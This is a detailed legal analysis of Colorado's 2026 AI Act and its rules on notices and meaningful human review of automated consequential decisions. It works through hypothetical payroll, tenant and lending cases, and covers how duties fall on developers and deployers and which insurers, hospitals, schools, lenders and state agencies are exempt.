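The August draft was more favorable to business in two ways. It extended the arrangement beyond lenders to others that must send notices under these federal statutes, including employers that screen applicants with background reports. It also accepted a federal notice that included the instructions and the explanation of rights but did not describe the system's role. A bank could therefore have told a borrower why it refused her without saying whether the software made the decision or only contributed to it. This second change appears to conflict with the statute, which requires the federal notice to meet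 all of the Colorado disclosure requirements.

Colorado's disclosure requirement also covers decisions for which a bank may owe no federal notice. The bank in the August example about overdue credit card debts sent no notice under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so it owed the customer a Colorado disclosure. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection among financial services, which extends the rules to automated decisions about existing accounts.

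Schools subject to the federal student privacy law can send the disclosure through the channels they already use for notices under that law.

### Whether people can contest a decision without its grounds

Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, thinks a right to review is of little use to people who do not know what to object to. Thornhill filed a comment on the interim draft rules on 24 October 2026 and summarizes it in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*.

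An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. Thornhill contrasts this with an applicant who learns that the employer required twelve months of relevant experience and had four on record for her. The second applicant can show that the record is wrong because she worked for fourteen months, argue that the employer misapplied its own criterion, or dispute what it inferred from the four months.

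Thornhill also separates the factors that produced a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. In the payroll case, the applicant scored 41 because of the missing page, and she was rejected because the employer chose to interview only the top twenty. She might dispute the score or argue that it is a poor way to choose payroll clerks. If the employer discloses only the factors or only the reasons, she may pursue the wrong objection.

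The August draft would have met this standard only some of the time. The department gave "credit score and length of employment" as an example of a sufficiently specific reason, although these are two categories of data with no explanation of what was wrong with either. In another example, which came much closer to what Thornhill wants, an organization refused a home buyer help with closing costs because her income was above the program's $75,000 limit. A buyer who earned $60,000 would know immediately that the organization had the wrong figure.

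Thornhill's argument is weaker when the mistake is visible in the file. A reviewer must consider the primary evidence, so one who reads the payroll applicant's résumé properly should find her six years of experience even if the applicant doesn't mention them. She needs the grounds for the decision much more when the file lacks the evidence that would help her, as when a former employer reported the wrong dates. She also needs them earlier, when she is deciding whether to ask for review. An applicant who is told only that the employer considered her "employment history" may assume that the other candidates were better and give up.

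Some systems have no single rule to disclose. A model may combine two hundred features, so an employer that names the three most important gives a simplified account of the score. Employers may also worry that applicants who know the exact thresholds will tailor their résumés to meet them. These are fair reasons not to require every detail, but they do not justify withholding the recorded fact that hurt the applicant most, which is usually the one she can best check.

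Thornhill also asked for other safeguards, and presented several as proposals rather than existing duties under Colorado law. Thornhill wanted people to get the grounds and supporting information in time to use them, and to be protected from avoidable harm while a review is pending. The reviewer should have authority to change the outcome, and the deployer should keep records, made at the time, of what its human decision-maker actually considered.

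The statute already provided for the reviewer's authority, and the adopted deadlines make access to information reasonably prompt. An employer that prepares to rebut the presumption of material influence will keep much of the record that Thornhill wants, but Staney describes no right for the applicant to see it.

On the grounds for the decision, Staney reports only that the disclosure must explain the tool's role, which the statute already required. It is therefore unclear whether the department kept its August demand for specific principal reasons. If it did, the applicant has a legal basis for insisting on more than a category of data. Otherwise, an employer could tell her just that it used software to rank her employment history, and she would have to request her personal data to find the missing page.

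## What the human review must include

Once the payroll applicant asks for human review, the employer must give her case to somebody. Under the definition that the Colorado General Assembly wrote into the 2026 Act, this reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also:

- consider relevant, available primary evidence;
- have training to conduct the review;
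- not default to the system's output; and
- have access to enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it.

A review must meet all of these conditions. An applicant has not received a meaningful human review if the reviewer is a trained senior manager who never opens her résumé, or an assistant who reads it carefully but cannot change the result.

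The Colorado Department of Law explained how it would apply this definition in Rule 7.7 of its August draft, which became Rule 8.7 in the interim draft of 6 October. The August draft contained the two features of the adopted review rule that Staney reports, the deadlines and a ban on help from AI. The draft's other terms show how the department read the statute, but employers should check them against the adopted text before relying on them.

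### Authority to change the decision

A head of recruiting who can add the payroll applicant to the interview list has the necessary authority, but a help-desk agent who can only forward her complaint does not. The power to modify a decision matters when the outcome can fall between yes and no. For example, a lender's reviewer might offer $12,000 to someone who asked for $20,000, and a landlord's reviewer might cut a $2,500 deposit to $1,800.

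The reviewer probably needs the power to change a rejection, not just approve it, because the applicant also has a right to reconsideration. Read literally, "approve, modify, or override" would let an employer appoint someone who can only approve, but that person couldn't meaningfully reconsider a rejection.

A reviewer may have formal authority but be afraid to use it. The Act does not address this. Under the August draft from the Colorado Department of Law, the reviewer could not be "subject to steering by the upper management", and the deployer had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. An employer would probably breach that rule if a vice president had to sign off on every reversal, or if reviewers who reversed too often lost their bonuses.

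The department did not explain how to distinguish steering from ordinary company policy. A bank can surely tell its reviewers not to lend to anyone whose debts exceed a set share of income, since that limit applies to every borrower. But telling reviewers that they reversed too many refusals last month is steering.

### Primary evidence, old and new

The Act does not define primary evidence, but the natural meaning is the material the system's data came from, such as a résumé, a pay slip, a rent ledger or a doctor's notes. A reviewer satisfies this condition by reading the payroll applicant's résumé, but not by reading only the profile the software extracted from it, because the profile lists "payroll experience: 0 years" and omits the page that would expose the mistake.

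Hiring adds a complication, because the employer rejected her by comparing her with other applicants. Her résumé can show six years of payroll work, but not whether she belonged among the twenty people the recruiter invited. To decide that, the reviewer must also read at least the weakest few of those twenty résumés. A reviewer who compared her real experience with the others' scores would be relying on the software again.

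The evidence must also be "available". A lender that buys a credit score may hold the score and the report behind it but not the borrower's bank statements. It could argue that the statements were not available to its reviewer, unless the borrower attached them to her request. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, the method for requesting review had to let people explain why they wanted one, identify the information they disputed and supply more evidence.

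The Act does not mention new evidence. But even without a rule, a deployer that refused to open a document attached to a request would struggle to argue that its reviewer had considered the relevant, available evidence.

To know what to attach, people need to see what the deployer had on file. The August draft treated a person's final score or ranking, and every input about that person, as personal data that the deployer had to hand over on request. The October draft still covered scores. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objected that disclosing them could help competitors or fraudsters work out how a proprietary model operates, and asked the department to require only the categories of data behind a score. A tenant often doesn't need the score if she has the inputs. The category "rental history" is a poor substitute for either, because it doesn't show that the landlord's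 records include a complaint he later withdrew.

### Training, expertise and knowledge of the system

The Colorado General Assembly required training without saying what it should cover or how long it should last. An employer could therefore claim that a twenty-minute video was enough. In August, the Colorado Department of Law proposed three subjects: accuracy and objectivity in making decisions, the information the system considers, and the reviewer's field. Reviewers would have to know the field well enough to recognize when more evidence would help and to understand that evidence.

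The department also said the reviewer needed a level of understanding "commensurate with" the nature of the outcome and the harm it caused. Someone who can read a credit report may be able to review the refusal of a store card. If a health insurer has refused to pay for a cancer drug, the reviewer should be able to follow the patient's medical record and judge whether the drug suits the patient.

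A reviewer who is an expert in payroll may know nothing about the software that scored the applicants, so the Act separately requires access to information about it. For a résumé scorer, it would probably be enough to know that the vendor built it to sort applications for office jobs, that it uses job titles, dates and education, that it often misreads résumés with two columns, and that it gave this applicant a 41 mainly because it found no payroll experience. Knowing only that 41 out of 100 is a low score would not be enough.

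The statute refers to the principal factors "used to generate the output", which most naturally means the output in the case under review. A list of the factors that matter most across all applicants may not include the one that counted most against this applicant. A rule in the August draft supports this reading. Under it, developers "should" include instructions, where appropriate, for finding the primary factors behind an output that influenced a specific decision. Because "should" is weaker than "must", a deployer whose vendor supplies only general documentation may be unable to meet its own obligation. Systems built on large language models may pose a particular problem, because the explanation the model writes for its score may not match what produced the score.

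The reviewer does not need the source code, the model's weights or other trade secrets. This limit is reasonable because few reviewers could learn anything from the weights, which are several billion numbers.

Neither the Act nor the August draft set a minimum time for a review. The adopted rules mention the time "reasonably necessary" for a decision, but Staney says this factor applies to the original decision-maker and that the deployer can use it to rebut the presumption of material influence. A company that allows its reviewers ninety seconds per case would still struggle to show that they had read the primary evidence.

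### Not defaulting to the output

This condition is the hardest to check because it concerns how the reviewer thinks. A reviewer may agree with the software. If the payroll reviewer reads the résumés and concludes that all twenty people on the interview list have more relevant experience than the applicant, the rejection can stand.

If a company instead instructs its reviewers to uphold the output unless they find a clear error, it has made the output the default, and its reviews probably fail even if the reviewers read every document. A closer case is a reviewer who reads the file, cannot decide, and follows the score. The wording probably covers this too, because a default is what people use when they have no other answer.

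The Colorado Department of Law proposed in August that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful". This is weak evidence, because a reviewer might reverse a refusal out of sympathy without reading anything. The department sensibly did not propose that upholding a decision indicates the review was not meaningful. Written reasons are better evidence in both cases, because they can show whether the reviewer noticed something in the file that the software could not have taken into account.

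### When a check of the software is enough

The August draft described a meaningful review as one that "could change" the adverse outcome, and the reviewer had to decide what kind of review could do that. If the request suggested that the software had malfunctioned, such as by transcribing a document wrongly, the review could consist of fixing the software and repeating the decision process. If the software had lacked important information or considered the wrong factors, or if the person's circumstances were unusual, the reviewer would usually have to look at additional evidence.

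In one of the Colorado Department of Law's examples, a property manager's software predicted that a tenant would not pay her rent, although she had no violations on her record and had always paid in full and on time. The reviewer knew how the software should work and suspected a fault, so the right first step was to audit the software. If the company could repair it, it could run the process again; otherwise, the reviewer had to judge the tenant's evidence *de novo* (from scratch).

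Another example required much less of the reviewer. A shopper applied for a store's credit card at the checkout, and the software rejected her application. The reviewer checked that the software was working, saw that her credit score was below the card's minimum, and confirmed the rejection. The department concluded that the reviewer did not have to examine the underlying evidence "because the ADMT functioned as expected".

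That is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires primary evidence for every meaningful human review. The department could reply that no other evidence was relevant, since nothing in the shopper's bank statements would have raised her credit score above the minimum. But a credit score is itself a computed output. If the credit bureau had confused her file with a stranger's, the refusal would have been a mistake even though the store's software worked correctly.

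Any deployer with a fixed cut-off could copy this example. If the example stayed in the adopted text, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which pressed the department in October for stronger rules, would have good reason to object.

### Independence from the first decision

The statutory definition does not stop the recruiter who rejected the payroll applicant from reviewing the rejection. The recruiter has authority, could take the training and could read all of the résumé this time. But people do not like to admit that they skipped a page, and the applicant would have little reason to trust the result.

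The Colorado Department of Law proposed in August that, "whenever feasible", the reviewer be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. If a recruiter made the decision, that recruiter's boss or a recruiter from another team would qualify. The recruiter's assistant would not, because an assistant who reversed the decision would have to tell a superior that it was wrong.

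The words "whenever feasible" matter most for small businesses. In a dental practice where the owner does all the hiring, everyone else is the owner's subordinate. The owner might have to review the rejection personally or pay an outsider to do it, and the draft did not make clear whether independent review counts as feasible if the owner could hire an outsider.

### The ban on help from AI

The August draft stated that "ADMT may not assist in the Meaningful Human Review". The adopted rules kept this ban. According to Staney, they say AI "may not assist" in the review.

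Without such a rule, an employer could respond to a complaint about one program by running a second one and asking a person to approve the result. If the second program learned from similar data, it might make the same mistake, and the reviewer might defer to it as readily as the recruiter deferred to the first.

The ban also rules out software that could help a reviewer find errors. Such software can compare a résumé with the data extracted from it and, in seconds, detect a missing page that a tired reviewer may overlook. A narrower rule could have allowed these tools and banned only those that recommend a result.

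The ban's scope depends on whether the adopted rule refers to ADMT or to AI in general. If it bans only ADMT, a landlord's reviewer can probably use software to translate a tenant's letter from Spanish, because tools that only translate or summarize are not ADMT. The reviewer could perhaps also have a language model summarize the file, but a reviewer who read only the summary would not have considered the primary evidence. If the rule bans all AI, the reviewer cannot use the translation software, and a tenant who writes in Spanish may have to wait until the landlord finds a Spanish speaker.

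The ban also fits awkwardly with the August proposal that a review could consist of repairing the software and repeating the process, because repeating the process normally means running the software. The two are compatible if the human alone decides what went wrong and how to fix it, and the software then produces a new output for the new decision. A person must still judge that output, or the applicant who asked for human review will get only a second automated score.

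### The answer and the record

The Act gives people an opportunity for review but does not expressly require the deployer to explain the result. The Colorado Department of Law proposed that the answer include four things:

- whether the reviewer confirmed or overrode the decision;
- what type of review the reviewer conducted;
- which factors the reviewer considered; and
- why the reviewer reached that result.

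The reasons had to address the evidence in the case, not just describe how the system generally weighs experience and education. Such reasons would help the payroll applicant even if she lost. A letter explaining that all twenty people on the interview list had at least eight years of payroll experience would assure her that somebody had noticed her six years.

The Colorado General Assembly did not mention reviews when it gave examples of the records that deployers must keep for three years, but a deployer could hardly prove that a review was meaningful without a record of it. The August draft named the contents:

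- the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training;
- the times of the review;
- the primary evidence that the reviewer had, including anything the person sent in;
- the reviewer's access to information about the system's intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors;
- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output; and
- a written justification.

The times when the reviewer opened and closed the file could be the most revealing entry. If a reviewer is logged as opening a forty-page file at 10:02 and closing it at 10:03, a well-written justification will not help the deployer much. The list also covers much of the record that Kerry Thornhill requested in the comment published by Contestability.

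A review may also extend the three-year retention period. If a reviewer's confirmation in April 2027 counts as a new consequential decision, the payroll employer must keep the file until April 2030 instead of January 2030. A cautious employer will use the later date.

### The Chamber's objection

In October, Crenshaw argued that the review rule was more prescriptive than the statute, which he said requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. He wanted the department to follow what he called the statutory, process-based standard.

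His summary of the statute leaves out three of its conditions: primary evidence, information about the system, and a reviewer who does not default to the output. A rule that enforces those conditions adds nothing to the statute. But the objection has some force against other parts of the August draft, because the statute's definition does not mention subordinates, steering by management, written reasons or AI assistance.

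The department can rely on the legislature's instruction to "clarify and implement" the right. Independence and protection from retaliation are fairly easy to defend as clarifications, because a reviewer who fears the boss has no real authority. Written reasons are also defensible, since without them neither the applicant nor the attorney general can tell whether a review took place. The ban on reviewers using AI is harder to justify, because the legislature prohibited only defaulting to a tool, and a reviewer can use one without doing that. The attorney general kept the ban anyway, so the Chamber did not get a rule confined to the statute's own words on this point.

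Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of their obligations. As a fallback, he suggested staged dates, starting with the highest-impact obligations. He gave human review as the example, even though he opposed the detailed rule. Staney reports no staged dates in the adopted rules.

### A tenant's review, done well and done badly

The Colorado Department of Law's fullest example is about a low-income tenant without a housing subsidy. Her property management company uses software to predict which tenants will pay their rent, based partly on their payments over the last two years and their history of lease violations. The software predicts that she will not pay, and the company declines to renew her lease. She requests her personal data and discovers that the list of violations omits the results of company investigations that found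 her not at fault for some of them. She asks for human review and sends proof.

Suppose that the software scores tenants from 0 to 100, and that the company rarely renews a lease below 50. This tenant scored 38. Her building manager looked at the score, glanced at her file and refused. The file lists three violations, two of them noise complaints for which the company later cleared her. She paid her rent on time in 22 of the last 24 months and was four days late in the other two. Two different reviews of her case might go like this:

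| | A review that meets the standard | A review that repeats the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A manager from another building, with training and power to renew the lease | The building manager's assistant, who needs the manager's approval to change anything |
| Evidence | The rent ledger, the lease and the letters clearing her of the noise complaints | The score and the list of three violations on the software's screen |
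| Knowledge of the software | Knows that it counts violations but has no record of how investigations ended | Knows that scores below 50 usually mean refusal |
| Use of the score | Gives it no weight, because two of the three violations should not count | Confirms that 38 is below 50 |
| Answer | Renews the lease, explaining that she was cleared twice and has paid every month | "We have carefully reviewed your file and confirmed our decision." |

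The review fails because the assistant had no authority, read no primary evidence and deferred to the score, even if the assistant spent half an hour on the file and wrote a polite letter.

The first reviewer could have refused the tenant and still met the standard. Suppose the ledger showed that the tenant had missed five payments and owed the company $4,500. The reviewer would still have to disregard the two noise complaints, but the debt would be a reason to refuse that did not depend on the software. The reviewer's answer should then mention the debt and acknowledge that the complaints no longer counted against the tenant.

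In a third kind of review, which is easier to mistake for a good one, the assistant accepts the tenant's proof, deletes the two complaints and runs the software again. Her score rises to 49, one point too low, and the company still refuses her. The rerun has some value, because under the August draft a person who had corrected personal data could have the decision process repeated with the right data and receive the result. But no human has considered whether someone who paid in each of the last 24 months is likely to pay next month. The statute entitles the tenant to both a reconsideration and a meaningful human review, and she has had only the reconsideration.

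### When the job or apartment has gone to someone else

The tenant is in a relatively good position because she already lives in the apartment. If the company lets her stay until the review ends, it can reverse its decision by signing a lease. A bank can also reopen an account, and an insurer can pay a claim it first refused, though the delay may have cost the customer money. The suspension the Colorado Department of Law proposed in August would help most with existing arrangements like these.

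The payroll job is different because one of the twenty interviewees may well start work before the review ends. Colorado law entitles the applicant to reconsideration of the decision, but it does not give her the job or require the employer to hold it open. It would also be unfair to dismiss the new clerk because the software misread somebody else's résumé.

The employer can still correct her record, withdraw the score of 41 so it doesn't affect her next application, and interview her when another payroll post opens. These steps could restore nearly everything she lost if the company hires clerks every month, but little if it hires one every five years. None of them appears in the Act, so she may have to ask for them. The August draft did forbid deployers from retaliating against people for using their rights, which should prevent the employer from marking her as a troublemaker.

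Rental housing falls in between. A landlord with 300 apartments may have another one free within weeks. A landlord with a single apartment at $1,800 a month would lose about $2,700 in rent by keeping it empty through a 45-day review, and would probably argue that a suspension was not possible. If the review favored the applicant but the apartment was already rented, the landlord would have admitted a mistake without having to fix it.

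The department noted in its examples that a meaningful human review does not protect a company from liability under other laws, so the applicant might still have a claim. If the software had used illegal information, or the original refusal was discriminatory, the landlord could not use a careful review afterwards as a defense.

Faster disclosure and review would help more people than any later remedy. The deadlines are maximums, and rereading one résumé takes a few minutes. If the payroll employer sent its disclosure on the day of the rejection and reviewed requests within a week, it could add the applicant to the interview list before the job was filled.

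## Who must provide the review, and when it may be refused

The payroll applicant sends her request for review to the employer that rejected her, because the Colorado General Assembly put the duty to provide review on the deployer. The employer has her résumé and the other applicants', knows what the job involves, and can add her to the interview list. The software's developer might be able to explain or even change her score of 41, but it can't offer her an interview.

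Zweifel-Keegan points out that Colorado's obligations apply to deployers of every size, including nonprofits. A food bank that uses software to rank candidates for a driver's job therefore owes them the same review as a supermarket chain would.

There are good reasons not to exempt small organizations. An applicant rejected by a ten-person firm has lost a job just as one rejected by a bank has, and the firm may well use the same software as the bank. Small firms also usually receive fewer requests for review. But some of the work is the same regardless of size, because someone has to take the training and read the vendor's documentation even if only one applicant a year asks for a review. A small deployer's main protection is the phrase "to the extent commercially reasonable".

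### What the developer must supply

The developer does not owe the applicant a review. It owes the deployer information, enough to understand how the system should and should not be used, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026), a summary from the law firm Troutman. The developer must describe:

- the intended uses of the tool and any uses it knows to be harmful or inappropriate;
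- the categories of data that it used to train the tool, as far as it knows them;
- the tool's known limitations and risks; and
- how to use and monitor the tool and, where applicable, how to carry out a meaningful human review.

The limitations and the instructions for review will help a reviewer most. Suppose the vendor in the payroll case writes: "The software sometimes misses text in two-column résumés. Compare the original file with the extracted work history." A reviewer who follows that advice will find the missing page in about a minute. A warning that "performance may vary with input quality" would not help. The Colorado Department of Law tried to rule out such warnings in its August draft, which required developers to give deployers a "meaningful understanding and accurate expectations" of a tool's limitations.

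However, the developer must disclose only the limitations it knows about, and the 2026 Act does not require it to look for more. For example, a developer that has never tested its software on two-column résumés has nothing to report about them.

The developer must also tell deployers within a reasonable time about material updates, which are changes likely to affect the tool's outputs or performance in its intended use. It can do this through release notes if it tells each deployer directly that they have been published. Cosmetic changes and most routine bug fixes don't count as material, but a fix that made the software read two-column résumés correctly would, because it would change people's scores.

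These notices can help with a review held months after the decision. If the vendor makes that repair in March 2027, the payroll employer's reviewer can learn from the notice that the January version had a fault that could explain the score of 41. The reviewer also needs to know which version scored the applicant. Developers must keep version identifiers and change logs for three years after creating them, so the vendor should be able to say what changed.

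A developer's duties, including documentation, apply only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool to influence consequential decisions, or did something similar. If a manager ranks applicants with a general-purpose chatbot whose maker forbids that use, the maker probably owes the employer nothing. The employer still owes the applicants a review, which its reviewer will have to do without the developer's instructions.

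### An employer, a recruiting firm and a vendor

Suppose the payroll employer had left the first stage of hiring to a recruiting firm. The firm rents the scoring software from a vendor, runs 300 résumés through it and sends the employer the top twenty names. The employer interviews those twenty and never sees a score. The woman with 41 points is among the other 280.

The recruiting firm is almost certainly a deployer. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft defined "deploy" as using covered ADMT in a way that materially influences a consequential decision, and the firm used the scores to decide who would be considered for a job. The employer could say that it used no software and only received a list of names.

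That defense is weak. In one of the department's August examples, an insurer hired an outside administrator to process claims, and the administrator's software was the sole basis for refusing a homeowner's claim. The department said the insurer still had to send the disclosure. If the same reasoning applies to hiring, an employer cannot avoid its duties by paying someone else to run the software.

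Under the most natural reading of the Act, both companies are deployers and the applicant can send her request to either. The General Assembly did not say how two deployers should divide the work, so each might assume the other has written to her, and she would hear from neither. The companies can prevent this by contract, because the Act leaves most commercial terms between businesses alone. But a contract only settles who does the work and who pays for it. If the recruiting firm agreed to handle every review and then ignored the requests, the employer would still have to answer to the attorney general.

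The reviewer is an individual "designated by the deployer", which does not require the person to be the deployer's employee. The employer could therefore designate somebody at the recruiting firm, as long as that person could add a candidate to the list after the employer had received it. A reviewer who could only recommend that the employer look at a twenty-first résumé would not have enough authority.

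The vendor may have built its scorer on a language model from a fourth company in the chain, an AI company. In August, the department called a business like this vendor a "midstream developer". MultiState explains that midstream developers would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the required documentation from the companies above them and pass on what the companies below them need. The vendor can pass on the AI company's documentation only if the AI company has written some. It may not have to write any about hiring, because the statute excludes a company whose component ends up in a covered tool without its actual knowledge.

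### When the vendor withholds information

If a recruiting firm asks a vendor why an applicant scored 41 and the vendor treats the answer as a trade secret, the vendor must at least tell the firm that it is withholding information.

The statute gives the firm less help with the review than with the notices. Developers must supply the information that deployers reasonably need to comply with the Act's section on notices and disclosures. That duty does not refer to the next section, which contains the right to review. A vendor could argue that it owes general instructions for human review but no explanation of any particular score.

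The recruiting firm has no comparable excuse. Its reviewer needs access to the principal factors behind the output, whether or not the vendor cooperates. But the reviewer does not need trade secrets, so the vendor can say "the software found no payroll experience" without revealing how many points that experience is worth. If the vendor won't disclose even that finding, it is probably claiming more secrecy than it needs.

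If the vendor still refuses, the recruiting firm's best course is to ignore the score and have a trained person compare the applicant's résumé with those on the list. This doesn't strictly meet the definition, because the reviewer still doesn't know what produced the score of 41. But the applicant gets a decision based on her experience, and the attorney general would have little reason to punish the firm for it. The firm would have a weak argument if it instead claimed that the vendor's refusal made a review commercially unreasonable, because it chose the vendor and could have asked for explanations in the contract.

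### Insurers

Insurance is one of the seven covered domains, but the Colorado General Assembly largely exempted it. An insurer that is subject to Colorado's 2021 statute on insurance algorithms counts as complying with the 2026 Act "in the practice of insurance". The 2021 statute prohibits unfair discrimination through outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models. The exemption depends on whether an insurer is subject to that statute, so on a literal reading, even an insurer that violated it would count as complying with the 2026 Act.

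A driver whose insurer uses a model to raise her premium therefore has no right to human review under the 2026 Act. The 2021 statute may protect her if the model discriminates unfairly, but not if the only error is the wrong mileage for her car. The General Assembly gave the state's insurance commissioner power to write new rules on notices and disclosures to consumers, but that grant does not mention review.

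An insurer not covered by the 2021 statute must send the Colorado disclosure after an adverse outcome, to the extent it applies. The disclosure must explain the right to review, which suggests that the insurer's customers have that right. But the exemption clause mentions only notice and disclosure for these insurers, so an insurer could argue that it owes nothing else. It would then be telling customers about a right and refusing to honor it, so the better reading is that they have the right to review.

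The exemption does not cover an insurer's own hiring, so someone who applies to be a claims clerk there has the full right to human review.

### Hospitals, health plans and medical devices

The 2026 Act's rules on notices, correction and review do not apply to "covered entities" under the federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), except when those entities make employment decisions. Covered entities are health plans, clearinghouses that process medical claims, and providers that handle transactions such as billing electronically, which nearly all hospitals and most clinics do.

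Suppose a Denver hospital uses one AI system to rank applicants for nursing jobs and another to decide which patients may join a pain management program. A nurse whom the first system ranks too low can ask for human review, but a patient whom the second system excludes cannot. The hospital must still give its patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

A provider qualifies for this exemption only if it operates from a location in Colorado. A Texas clinic that treats Coloradans by video must therefore offer a review that the Denver hospital does not have to offer. The clinic's patients have the stronger right, which is odd if the aim is to protect patients.

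Hospitals have an additional duty when they use covered ADMT to decide whether a patient qualifies for financial help, such as discounted care. They must describe the decision and the software's role, name the types of information they relied on, and tell the patient how to request correction and "meaningful human review or reconsideration, where applicable". The General Assembly did not make clear whether that last phrase entitles the patient to a review or only to information about any review the hospital offers. The exemption still applies to the section that creates the right to review, but the General Assembly also wrote that a hospital needs no separate appeal process if it provides these "review opportunities", so it evidently expected some to exist.

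Many patients can appeal under other laws. Federal law lets most people with private health insurance appeal an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment, first to the insurer and then to an outside reviewer. Patients usually have no comparable appeal when a hospital's software moves them down a waiting list.

The exemption for medical devices depends on the product, not the organization using it. The Act's main provisions "do not apply to a medical device" that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. This makes little difference in hospitals, which are mostly exempt anyway. It could matter more in employment decisions, because the device exemption has no exception for them. For example, a trucking company could claim the exemption if it rejected a driver because such a device classed him as having severe sleep apnea. But if the company fed the device's reading into a separate program that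 scored drivers for safety, the driver could ask for review of the rejection, because the scoring program would not be a medical device.

### Schools

Schools subject to the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal student privacy law, can use their existing procedures for inspecting and amending student records, along with any district complaint or appeal process. If they do, they must offer parents, guardians or eligible students a reasonable way to request correction of inaccurate data and, where applicable, reconsideration.

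This leaves students with less than the full right, because the reconsideration does not have to meet the definition of meaningful human review. A school can probably send a complaint about a scholarship to a committee with no training in reviewing software and no information about how it works. The federal procedure for amending records lets a family challenge an inaccurate record, but not a grade or other judgment that the school recorded accurately.

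A rejected university applicant may have a stronger claim to human review than a current student. FERPA defines a student as someone who is or has been in attendance, so a person who has never enrolled is not an eligible student and can't use the university's student record procedures. The university would struggle to show that those procedures satisfy the 2026 Act for applicants, so it may owe them the ordinary review. It could reply that the General Assembly exempted deployers subject to FERPA from setting up a second review process for any decision about education. The applicant has the better argument, because the exemption is based on the assumption that the school has a process the person can use.

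Schools not covered by FERPA must offer the full review. In one of the Colorado Department of Law's August examples, one such school, a private high school, rejected an applicant partly because of what its software inferred from the applicant's social media accounts. The family could ask a trained person at the school to examine those inferences.

### Lenders

The Act relieves lenders of duplicate notices but not of human review. The relief covers only "the notice or disclosure requirements of this section", and the right to review is in a different section, which has no equivalent provision for lenders. The General Assembly also suggested that the federal notice could explain how to exercise "any rights" under the Act, which would make no sense if borrowers had none.

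A bank must still review a loan refusal if the applicant asks, even if it sent a notice that fully complies with federal law. The same is true of an employer that sends federal notices after a background check.

Lenders also tried to narrow the duty through the definition of a financial or lending service. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms and banks, asked the department in September to exclude servicing, maintenance and collections from that definition. PYMNTS reports that the department instead included servicing and collections in the adopted rules.

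### Whether a state agency is a deployer

Colorado's law covers decisions about public benefits, but it may not give a right to human review to a Coloradan whose food assistance ends because of a computer's calculation. The duty to provide review falls on a deployer, defined as "a person doing business in Colorado", and it isn't obvious that a state agency or county benefits office fits that definition.

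The General Assembly did not define "person" in this part of the law. Colorado's general statutory definitions count government agencies as persons unless the context requires otherwise. But the state's Consumer Protection Act, which contains the 2026 Act, defines the term to cover individuals, corporations and other legal or commercial entities, without mentioning government. Even if an agency is a person, few people would describe its decisions about food assistance as doing business.

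Other parts of the 2026 Act support reading "deployer" to include agencies. The General Assembly listed "essential government services and public benefits, including eligibility and renewal determinations" as a covered domain, and government offices make most of those determinations. If agencies are not deployers, this domain covers little more than private contractors and charities. The provision on schools also refers to a "district" complaint or appeal process. School districts are public bodies, and they would not need a special way to comply if the Act didn't apply to them.

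There is only weak evidence that the duty to provide review does not extend to benefits offices. The General Assembly appropriated money only to the Department of Law, with none for benefits offices to train reviewers, but legislatures often give agencies duties without money. "Commercially reasonable" is also a strange limit for an office that has no customers or profits, but the drafters could have written it with businesses in mind.

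Agencies are probably deployers, but the attorney general or a court will have to decide. Attorneys general may not be eager to, because they also represent most state agencies. Even if agencies are not deployers, people who lose benefits still have older protections. The US Constitution generally requires a hearing before a state cuts off welfare payments, and federal rules provide hearings for food assistance and Medicaid. These hearings are often stronger than Colorado's new review because the official who conducts them does not work for a business with an interest in the result.

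### What "commercially reasonable" means

The phrase "to the extent commercially reasonable" replaced the 2024 Act's limit of technical feasibility. The new limit does not apply to correction, so a deployer with good grounds to refuse a review must still explain how to get the data corrected.

The Colorado General Assembly did not define "commercially reasonable", but American lawyers know the phrase from other fields. A lender that repossesses a car, for example, must sell it in a commercially reasonable manner. The lender doesn't have to get the highest possible price, and it can defend a sale by showing that dealers normally sell such cars in the same way. Comparison with normal practice works less well for human review, because no normal practice exists yet. If most employers began by refusing requests, each could cite the others as proof that refusal was normal.

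In August, the Colorado Department of Law proposed a draft that partly addressed when a deployer may refuse human review. According to MultiState, the draft would have reversed the usual presumption and required the deployer to justify a refusal if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need. For example, a landlord whose software led it to end a family's lease would have had to justify refusing a review.

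SIFMA asked the department to define basic human needs narrowly, as food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and to make clear that the presumption did not extend to lending decisions. The narrow list is sensible, since a presumption that covered every adverse decision would not single out the serious ones. Excluding all lending is harder to defend. A boat loan has nothing to do with basic needs, but a family that can't refinance its mortgage may lose its home. The department could have dealt with this by making the presumption depend on the loan's purpose.

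The adopted rules specify when companies can decline a request, according to PYMNTS. The headline of an article Staney links to describes the result as a "commercial reasonableness roadmap". A deployer that wants to refuse a review should start from the grounds in those rules. The statute's wording and the August presumption suggest that the factors likely to count are the cost of the review relative to the deployer's means, the harm to the person, and whether a review could still change anything. It should also matter whether the deployer caused the difficulty, for instance by filling the job before the review began.

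### A large lender and a small employer

Suppose that a large lender refuses 80,000 applications from Coloradans each year with the help of software. A review takes 45 minutes, including the written answer, and an hour of a reviewer's time costs $50. The small employer has twelve staff and receives 2,000 applications for one office job. It interviews the ten people whom its software ranks highest and rejects the other 1,990 without an interview. Reviewing one of those rejections takes fifteen minutes. The work then depends on how many people ask:

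| Share of rejected applicants who ask | Lender: reviews per year | Lender: hours | Employer: reviews | Employer: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 | 1,200 | 40 | 10 |
| 20% | 16,000 | 12,000 | 398 | 100 |
| 100% | 80,000 | 60,000 | 1,990 | 498 |

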